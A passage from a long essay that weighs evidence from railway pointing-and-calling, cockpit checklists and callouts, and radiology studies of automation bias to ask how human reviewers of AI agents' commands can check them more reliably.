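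This is one small experiment, and the people in it spent their second attending to the task, which may be more than they would do while waiting for a button to unlock. Still, the time the gesture took may account for some or even most of the improvement in the famous 85 percent result, which came from a comparison with doing nothing. The eye-tracking result shows that pointing does more than delay people, because Haga's shapes stayed on the screen for a fixed time whether or not anyone pointed. The institute also found that 29 people counted scattered dots on paper more accurately when they pointed at them, but in that task the finger helps by keeping track of which dots the person has already counted, which is different from making them think.

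### Does it keep people alert?

People often say that moving and hearing one's own voice prevent drowsiness. IEEE EMBS describes a driving-simulator study in which five people had more oxygen-rich blood in the front of the brain when they pointed and called than when they read signals silently. The researchers did not test whether this reduced mistakes, and moving an arm while speaking would probably change blood flow anyway.

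The institute's fifth experiment did measure mistakes. About 20 people spent an hour watching for a rare target among irrelevant signals that appeared once a minute, and the researchers analyzed the second half hour, when vigilance should have declined. Compared with doing nothing, people made fewer errors when they pointed with a slightly bent arm and called in a moderate voice, but more when they used a straight arm and a loud voice. MLIT attributes the extra errors to fatigue.

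The experiment compared three conditions with about 20 people, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. But the vigorous version resembles the gesture that railways and ministries teach, and this is the only one of the five experiments that lasted long enough to resemble a working shift. It at least shows that a more emphatic response is not always better.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

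The most frequently cited result from real work comes from New York's subway. One conductor, in the middle of the train, opens all the doors. A striped board hangs halfway along the platform, and if it is in front of the conductor's window, the whole train is in the station. Mental Floss dates the first boards to around the First World War, but conductors did not have to point at them until 1996. The transit authority traces the rule to Japan, according to Now I Know's *Safety Zebras*. The magazine Flight Safety Australia reports that, according to a spokeswoman for the authority, incidents of trains stopping in the wrong place fell by 57 percent within two years.

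This is weak evidence. The magazine gives a percentage without the number of incidents, so the 57 percent fall could be a drop from seven to three. There was no comparison with a subway that kept its old rules. The authority introduced the rule after a series of incidents in which conductors opened doors inside the tunnel, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one even without a new rule. New rules also bring training and closer supervision, which could reduce errors on their own.

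The figure is also odd because conductors point at the board after the train has stopped, so pointing cannot change where the driver stops it. Pointing could keep a conductor from opening the doors of a badly placed train, and perhaps the spokeswoman meant those incidents. If she meant that fewer trains stopped in the wrong place, something besides the pointing must have improved.

Sudo and Kiyohara (2020) made a more careful attempt at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima. In *Correlation between “Pointing and Calling” method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, they point out that all earlier studies of the method's effectiveness had used screens or simulated work. They had 30 production workers point and call as usual for ten working days, then three times as often for another ten. The workers grew more tired, but no errors were recorded in either period, so the study couldn't show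 whether pointing and calling more often reduced errors.

The study was unlikely to detect a difference. The factory normally records about 17 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, or somewhat more than one every 20 working days. At that rate, 20 working days would pass without any about a quarter of the time by chance. Even if extra pointing and calling cut errors by half, the study would have needed nearly three years under each rule to have a good chance of showing it. The workers also already pointed and called in the first period, so the study compared the usual amount with a larger amount and can't show whether the usual amount helps.

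Supporters also mention the safety of Japanese trains, but accident records are weak evidence for or against the gesture because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The Shinkansen, the high-speed network, has carried more than ten billion passengers without one dying in a derailment or collision, according to Flight Safety Australia, but it also has its own tracks and automatic train control. Drivers on Japan's ordinary lines point and call as well, and in 2005 a train derailed at Amagasaki and killed 107 people.

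In practice, people may not point and call at all. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, observed 70 tasks on an Osaka building site that called for pointing and calling, and did not see it once. Kajita (2017), in the Osaka University thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, found that pointing and calling still prevented errors under time pressure, although people gave less attention to the pointing itself.

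### Reading a signal and judging an action

Nishiue, a former conductor, describes the kind of mistake that the method is best at preventing. Soon after he started working alone, he skipped the call in which he should have read out the departure time, and he signaled for a train to leave one minute early. The driver noticed and did not move. Nishiue knew the rule and could have read the correct time, so this was a slip rather than a bad decision. Shinohara and colleagues also think that the method works mainly against slips, especially in habitual actions such as locking up a house. They consider it useless or even harmful where speed matters more than accuracy.

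All of the experiments that counted errors used tasks with one correct answer. Participants knew the rule for finding it, and they could see the information they needed or had just seen it. The laboratory evidence that pointing and calling reduces slips in such tasks is fairly good, though the size of the benefit in real work is unknown. None of the experiments asked people to decide whether an instruction was sensible. A driver who calls "Limit 65" confirms what the sign says but doesn't need to consider whether 65 is a safe speed for the curve ahead, because an engineer decided that before putting up the sign.

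Someone reviewing an agent's command has to do the engineer's job as well as the driver's. In the customer-deletion example, reading the screen aloud might well correct a reviewer who wrongly believed the agent was working on a test copy, but it probably wouldn't help one who had never thought about the difference between old accounts and inactive ones.

The pause with the hand beside the ear is the only part of the gesture that requires judgment, because the worker is supposed to use it to consider whether things are really in order. The institute's one-second delay is the closest any of these experiments came to testing that pause, but participants there were judging which of two numbers was larger.

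Railways also decide in advance what their staff should point at. The rulebook lists the striped board, so a conductor doesn't have to work out that it matters. For an agent's command, the tool's designers could specify some things to read out, such as the name of the database and the number of records affected. But in the deletion example, the reviewer could not have pointed at the invoices, because they were not on the screen.

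## What do callouts and checklists in aviation show?

Airline pilots have to say aloud what they see, and a second pilot hears them and should object if what they say is wrong. A Japanese train driver who works alone also points and calls, but nobody else hears the call.

On every flight, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who keeps track of the aircraft's position, its systems and what the pilot flying is doing. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, so a first officer often has to monitor a captain. Airlines used to call the monitoring role "pilot not flying", and many renamed it because crews tended to treat monitoring as secondary.

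### What the pilots say and where they look

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes how a challenge-and-response checklist works. The pilots first set the controls in a standard order, then use the checklist to go over the most important ones again. Before landing, the pilot monitoring reads out "landing gear". The pilot flying looks at the indicator lights and answers "down, three green", meaning that all the wheels are down and locked. The pilot monitoring then looks at the lights too.

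A callout is a scripted statement that a pilot must say aloud at a set point in a flight. As the aircraft nears the altitude where it should level off, the pilot monitoring calls "1,000 feet to go". The pilot has to watch the altimeter to make this call on time, and the call reminds both pilots to check that the autopilot levels the aircraft off. A chime sounds at about the same moment, but the pilot should speak first so that the crew has two independent warnings.

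At a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet above the ground, the stabilized-approach callout requires the pilot monitoring to check the aircraft's speed, rate of descent, alignment with the runway, flaps, landing gear and engine power against fixed limits. If any of these is outside its limit, that pilot calls "Unstable" and the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

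The checklist is the closest of the three to a forced response, since the pilot monitoring asks a question and should wait for the answer. No question prompts a callout, so the pilot has to remember to make it.

### Answering before looking

For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Pilots often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the challenge, without checking the item. Some read out several items at once and got a string of answers back. A few seemed to sense that this was a poor check, because after giving all the answers they looked over the controls to see whether the answers had been true. Almost all the interviewed pilots said checklists often turned into an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song".

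In 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed after taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps retracted. The cockpit recording includes the challenge "flaps" and the expected reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The reply came in less than a second, which left hardly any time to check the flaps.

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the actual value of an item wherever possible, instead of saying "set" or "checked". They quote a pilot who answered "checked and set" late one night and noticed during takeoff that the instruments still showed the speeds for the previous landing. He pointed out that reading out the number would have taken no longer.

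The first officer on Flight 1141 did state a value, but fifteen was presumably a familiar setting that the officer could say from habit. Takeoff speeds are harder to recite without looking because they vary with the aircraft's weight. Requiring people to state a value is therefore a better test when the value changes often. A reviewer whose agent always works on the same database will soon be able to type its name without reading the screen, but not the number of records the next command affects.

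Some checklist items are also too vague. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) gives an example in which a first officer asks "Pressurization?", and the captain glances at the landing altitude control, one of eight controls on the panel, and answers "Set". In 2005, a Helios Airways crew took off from Cyprus with the pressurization system set to manual, having missed the setting before the flight and on two checklists. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Dismukes and Berman suggest that where one item covers several controls, the pilot should have to give a separate answer for each.

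### Sixty ordinary flights

Accidents are a poor guide to how often checks fail, because a flight on which the checklist catches the mistake rarely becomes an accident. So Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 normal flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat. He recorded every deviation from the written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

| What the pilots were doing | Deviations | Share corrected |
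|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring, including callouts | 391 | 6% |
| Total | 899 | 18% |

Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under one percent of the occasions when they could have, so the total is less alarming than it looks. They also traced the consequences of the deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Pilots may also have noticed some trivial deviations and sensibly said nothing. Earlier studies reported that crews caught 36 percent of errors on normal flights and 63 percent in a simulator, but those researchers probably ignored many of the minor deviations that Berman recorded.

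Berman's method could also have missed problems. He was the only observer on each flight, and he used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. He could not have told whether a pilot who faced the right panel was taking it in. The crews also knew he was there and had agreed to it.

The six percent in the monitoring row is the most worrying figure for anyone designing a review procedure. Pilots left out 113 required verifications, and only one of these omissions was corrected. If a pilot doesn't check a switch that is already in the correct position, nothing goes wrong, so nobody learns that the check was missed. Dismukes and Berman think pilots' checking habits can slowly erode this way without the pilots noticing. By contrast, crews corrected 14 of 18 mistakes with the autopilot control panel, perhaps because the effects of those mistakes are easier to see.

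Pilots missed the "1,000 feet to go" call, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. The chime is very reliable, so a busy pilot can easily come to wait for it. But if someone has set the autopilot wrongly, the chime may not sound, which is when the crew needs the spoken call. Dismukes and Berman doubt that urging pilots to make the call would change much. They suggest studying whether airlines should accept that it will often come late and concentrate on preventing wrong altitude settings. A similar problem could arise if reviewers had to name a risk beside an automatic warning that was usually right, since many would probably copy it.

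### Does a second person help?

On Berman's flights, two trained pilots checked each other, but most deviations still went uncorrected. Rank seems to be part of the reason. Monitoring captains corrected 28 percent of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected only 12 percent of the flying captain's. The observations can't show whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to speak up.

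Linda Skitka tested the effect of a second person, using a version of the simulated flight task in which her students had followed a faulty computer aid. In the experiment, reported in *Automation*, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to monitor and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. As in the earlier experiment, everyone knew that only the aid could be wrong.

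On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If each member of a pair had checked independently and as well as a person working alone, the pair should have missed only about one event in ten, instead of three in ten. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though a small one could have gone undetected. The copilots had other work to do, and people often make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Both would also be true of a second reviewer with a full queue of approvals.

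Skitka also told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group was also told to verify, and learned about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. This third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for people told only that they could verify. The order to verify did not reliably help by itself, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. None of the training reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid did not announce them.

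Nobody in the experiment had to say what the gauge showed before pressing a button. The results are therefore evidence against reminders, which people can ignore without anyone knowing, but they don't show whether requiring an answer would have helped. They also suggest that explaining the problem to reviewers is worth doing, though the trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

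Another possibility is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in highly automated cockpits and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that putting reviewers' names on their approvals would have the same effect.

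The pilots in this experiment also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who writes "I checked the dates of the last orders" could therefore be honestly mistaken.

### Landing from an unstable approach

When a pilot notices a problem and says so, the crew still has to act. On 11 of Berman's 60 flights, the approach was unstable at some point. Two crews fixed the problem before the final height at which the approach had to be stable. Of the other nine, one went around, as the rules required, and eight landed. Monitoring pilots left out required callouts during these approaches. None of them told the pilot flying the exact deviation, such as "twenty knots fast", though their airlines didn't require this.

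The industry's record is even worse. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3 percent of those cases. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of them.

These figures don't record whether the pilot monitoring spoke up, so some crews may have landed because nobody made the callout. But if monitoring pilots called out at least one unstable approach in ten, crews must have landed after at least 70 percent of those callouts, because there were so few go-arounds. It therefore seems likely that crews often hear a correct callout and land anyway.

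Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue, and concluded that pilots do not consider the rules realistic. Pilots have some grounds for this view. They report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. All eight crews who continued on Berman's flights stabilized the aircraft before touchdown, five of them by 500 feet. But one stabilized only at 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. Dismukes and Berman warn that pilots who make such landings on long runways without consequences may misjudge the danger on a short one.

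The same could happen with risk naming. A reviewer might correctly write that a command would delete invoices and then approve it, because any answer unlocks the approve button. A serious enough answer should probably keep the button locked and trigger another step, such as a second person's decision or a request for the agent to change its plan.

### Fixed standards and open judgments

The clearest evidence on which mistakes colleagues fail to challenge comes from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The NTSB examined 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had identified the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The investigators counted 70 such failures, and in 53 of these the unchallenged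 error was a cause of the accident.

Some kinds of error went unchallenged much more often than others:

| Kind of error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as leaving a required switch off | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |

The NTSB explains that a procedural error cannot be disputed. If the transponder, a radio device that identifies the aircraft, should be on before takeoff and is off, a first officer only has to point this out. To challenge a captain's decision, the first officer has to conclude that the captain's judgment is wrong, choose a moment to say so, and risk appearing to question the captain's authority. In one accident, the captain failed to work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft, and the first officer did not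 raise his concern in time. A fuel gauge shows how much fuel is left, but the crew still has to decide when to stop waiting and land.

These percentages would not apply to ordinary flights. When a first officer talks a captain out of a bad decision, there may be no accident to investigate, so unchallenged decisions are probably overrepresented. This might account for some of the difference between the rows, but the gap between 55 and 15 percent is large, and the NTSB's explanation for it is plausible.

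Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act, such as not going around. With an omission, nothing happens at a particular moment to trigger an objection, and the monitoring pilot can keep hoping that the captain is about to act. Permission prompts are even less suited to catching omissions, because they appear only when an agent tries to do something. If an agent doesn't make a backup before a risky change, no prompt will appear for the missing backup.

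A fixed standard makes an error easier to see and point out, although the go-around figures show that people may still disregard it. Someone also has to set the standard in advance. A pilot can say "twenty knots fast" because the crew worked out the landing speed before the approach. In the customer-deletion example, the reviewer can read the number 48,210 but has nothing to compare it with. If whoever requested the deletion had set a limit of 8,000 customers, the excess would be obvious.

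But software could then compare the two numbers and block the command without asking a reviewer. Blajev and Curtis similarly recommend automatic alerts about unstable approaches, which they think could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions. So a company could often automate the checks that suit callouts best. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the customers should be deleted at all, which is more like the captains' decisions that first officers often left unchallenged.

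## What does radiology show about judging before or after seeing the AI's answer?

Radiologists read medical images for signs of disease, and many now work with an AI system that gives its own assessment of the same image. Like someone reviewing an agent's command, they have to judge whether the AI is right, with no measurement that can settle the question.

Hospitals and researchers combine the radiologist's and the AI's opinions in three main ways. In concurrent reading, the AI's result is already on the screen when the radiologist opens the image, just as a permission prompt shows the agent's command. In human-first reading, a kind of predict-first review, the radiologist records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's result and may change the diagnosis. In the third, the AI's result stays hidden unless it contradicts a decision the radiologist has already made. If it does, an alert prompts the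 radiologist to look again.

If anchoring is what makes people rely too much on AI, human-first reading and alerts should help.

### When the AI's answer comes first

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, with a suggested rating beside each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

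| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was fictional, and a system that is right ten times in a row and then wrong 30 percent of the time is well suited to mislead people. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions improving the ratings. But even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong, and it is hard to believe they would have done so badly alone.

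Computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots, had a similar effect. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite an experiment on cancers that the software had missed. Readers without the software recognized 46 percent of these cancers, while readers with it recognized 21 percent.

Experience seems to protect people, though studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but in only 7 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Each group probably had only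 three readers, so this result is only weak evidence against Dratsch's finding that experts are vulnerable too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers, but advanced trainees did as well as before.

Reliance can also grow over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI reported at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. An experiment that lasts an afternoon would miss this change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the rate of agreement doesn't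 show which.

Some evidence also suggests that early advice changes how people search an image. In a small pilot, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), radiologists whose chest X-rays came with the AI's boxes already drawn took longer and moved their eyes differently. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer does at least the initial search without those boxes.

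### Looking first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared concurrent and human-first reading in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI's output showed a confidence score for the presence of each finding, with a red triangle beside scores of 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight filled in the whole form first, clicked a button to reveal the results, and could then revise their answers.

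| | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain. Chance could easily produce the four-point advantage in the bottom row, since the standard errors are 2 and 4 points.

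The evidence that order changed people's behavior is stronger. A finding that the AI rates at 61 percent is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59 percent, but only the first is flagged with a triangle. In Fogliato's statistical model, crossing that cutoff raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 points with concurrent reading and by 11 points with human-first reading. The triangles can't easily account for even the 11-point increase, because the human-first radiologists added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the AI's answers, or about 4 percent of the flags they saw. The difference between the two groups is therefore more reliable evidence than either increase alone.

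Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, but it doesn't seem to have made them much better at telling which was which. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate, more than either group, so some of the added disagreement was with correct answers. If we take the bottom two rows of the table at face value, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it reduces total mistakes only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If the AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a mistake on that case would have to be about 50 times as bad as a mistake on any other to justify answering first. That is plausible for an agent that might delete a database, though the estimates behind the calculation are shaky.

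The radiologists also changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, and where they had disagreed with the AI, they kept their own view about 95 percent of the time. Skitka's students, by contrast, often deferred to the computer. Experts may be harder to persuade than students. But the human-first radiologists had also finished the form, and the effort of reopening it may have discouraged changes.

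The form only weakly forced a response. Every answer started at "no" and 0 percent, so a radiologist who found nothing could leave all 33 entries untouched. The software could not distinguish a "no" that the radiologist had considered from one left in place without checking for the finding.

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Radiologists' speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a slowdown of a minute. Those in the human-first group also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

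Order seems to have mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first reported 67 percent of these flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is only suggestive. The groups were also small and possibly uneven. The company had selected 24 radiologists, and if it split them equally, four dropped out of the human-first group and one out of the other.

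### Weighing two opinions

A radiologist who judges an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer still has to decide how much weight to give that answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists.

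The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved theirs about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which was not available to the AI, did improve their accuracy.

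To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds, where a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often the AI gives a particular score to patients with the disease than to patients without it. An ideal reasoner would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own evidence, to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d, which was close to 1). They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

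Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20 percent. The AI's score, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 6. But the score depends mostly on the same shadow, so it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, which makes the correct probability 27 percent. A radiologist who starts from the full 6 but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and arrives at 38 percent. If the hospital orders more tests above 33 percent, the AI has caused a needless test. People can therefore underweight an AI in general and still be too easily persuaded in a particular case.

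Agarwal and colleagues also had 35 of the radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients again with it. The AI changed their estimates about as much as it changed those of radiologists who had never seen the patients before, and it had almost no effect on accuracy in either case. Answering first did not reduce the AI's influence on these radiologists, whereas Fogliato's radiologists hardly changed their answers.

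The delay may be the reason. Radiologists in Agarwal's experiment read dozens of other patients' cases between the two readings, so they may have forgotten their first answers, while Fogliato's radiologists had just finished theirs. If so, a prediction has to be recent to make a difference. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case twice.

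They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a case should usually go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

### When the AI's answer stays on record

Radiologists may also go along with an AI to protect themselves. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by having six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they received results from an invented AI that was wrong about 12 of the X-rays. The experimenters said before one of these three sessions that they would delete the AI's results, and before the other two that they would keep them on file. In the last session, the AI also drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal.

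The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. These are the error rates of the other five on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong:

| Session | Missed cancers (4 X-rays) | Needless follow-ups (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

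The wrong results did a lot of harm, since the same people had missed almost none of these cancers on their own. The effect of the record is much less certain. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 readings, so the difference between 80.5 and 86.0 percent is about two readings. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. The boxes seem to have reduced missed cancers, but they always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

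Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be larger with a real patient file. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7 percent when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them in court.

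Giving an answer before seeing the AI's might therefore make people more willing to disagree with it, because disagreeing would be safer for them. This is only a guess, because the study asked jurors, not radiologists. The extra reading did not help the patient in the story, who suffered the same brain damage either way.

### Alerts that challenge a finished reading

The largest body of evidence on the third arrangement comes from PRAIM, a study of Germany's breast screening program. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used the AI software.

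The software had a safety net. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the worrying area and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the AI's suggestion. This is what happened:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 |
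| Clinic called the woman back for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48 percent of the alerts, compared with about 5 percent of the disagreements in Fogliato's experiment. A missed cancer is a stronger reason to reconsider than a minor finding in a dog. The alerts also appeared for fewer than one woman in a hundred, and each required an answer about a single decision. Fogliato's radiologists saw results for 33 findings on one screen and could move on without responding to any particular disagreement.

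Cancer was also more common among the cases that the alerts prompted radiologists to reconsider. About 6 in 1,000 screened women had breast cancer, which is rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter. Among women for whom an alert appeared, at least 9 in 100 had it.

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. This may be a slight overstatement, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have caught some of them. No one knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because some cancers become apparent only years later.

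Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women either way. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had already tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues corrected for these choices statistically, and the result held up under many alternative analyses. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

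Those "normal" tags also made PRAIM only a partial test of looking first. The AI tagged 59 percent of mammograms in its group as normal, and radiologists could see the tags before they opened the images. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one the AI left unclassified. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may even make automation bias useful, by discouraging radiologists from calling back healthy women. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms.

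### Is it the order or the AI?

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's main weakness by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, gives the trial's earlier results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44 percent.

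Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one, since these include the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI-supported screening misses many more cancers. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

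MASAI is good evidence that AI can improve screening. It doesn't show whether radiologists should examine the images before seeing the AI's results, because it compared a whole system that included AI with one without AI. PRAIM has the same limitation. A better AI would probably find more cancers whenever radiologists saw its results, so to measure the effect of order, researchers would have to show the same AI's results at different times.

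Other screening programs don't ask the first radiologist to reconsider. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists never saw the AI's results while reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when no radiologist had found anything. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used an AI to send cases for another review after two radiologists had read them, and found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Both designs keep the first judgments independent and don't depend on radiologists' willingness to reverse themselves, but somebody else has to be available to settle disagreements.

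None of these studies isolates the effect of a required prior answer. Fogliato and colleagues come closest, but their human-first group, unlike the other group, examined the image without the AI, had to write down a diagnosis, and got a second look afterward. Any of these differences could have made that group less likely to agree with the AI.

More recent studies often have people answer before seeing the AI's answer, but don't test the effect of doing so. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyzes seven studies of clinicians, all of whom gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people reading joint X-rays with AI had to select the abnormal features they saw, make a diagnosis and rate their confidence before the AI's answer appeared. The study compared this demanding forced response with reading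 without any AI.

A cleaner experiment would show all the radiologists the same images and AI answers, but have some record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and others only look at the image for the same amount of time. Bernstein, in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), says the best way to compare arrangements is to have radiologists read the same cases under each, though such studies take a lot of time and money.

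## Does naming what could go wrong help?

Japanese safety trainers and American project managers were asking people to name what could go wrong decades before AI agents existed.

### Hazard prediction training and the premortem

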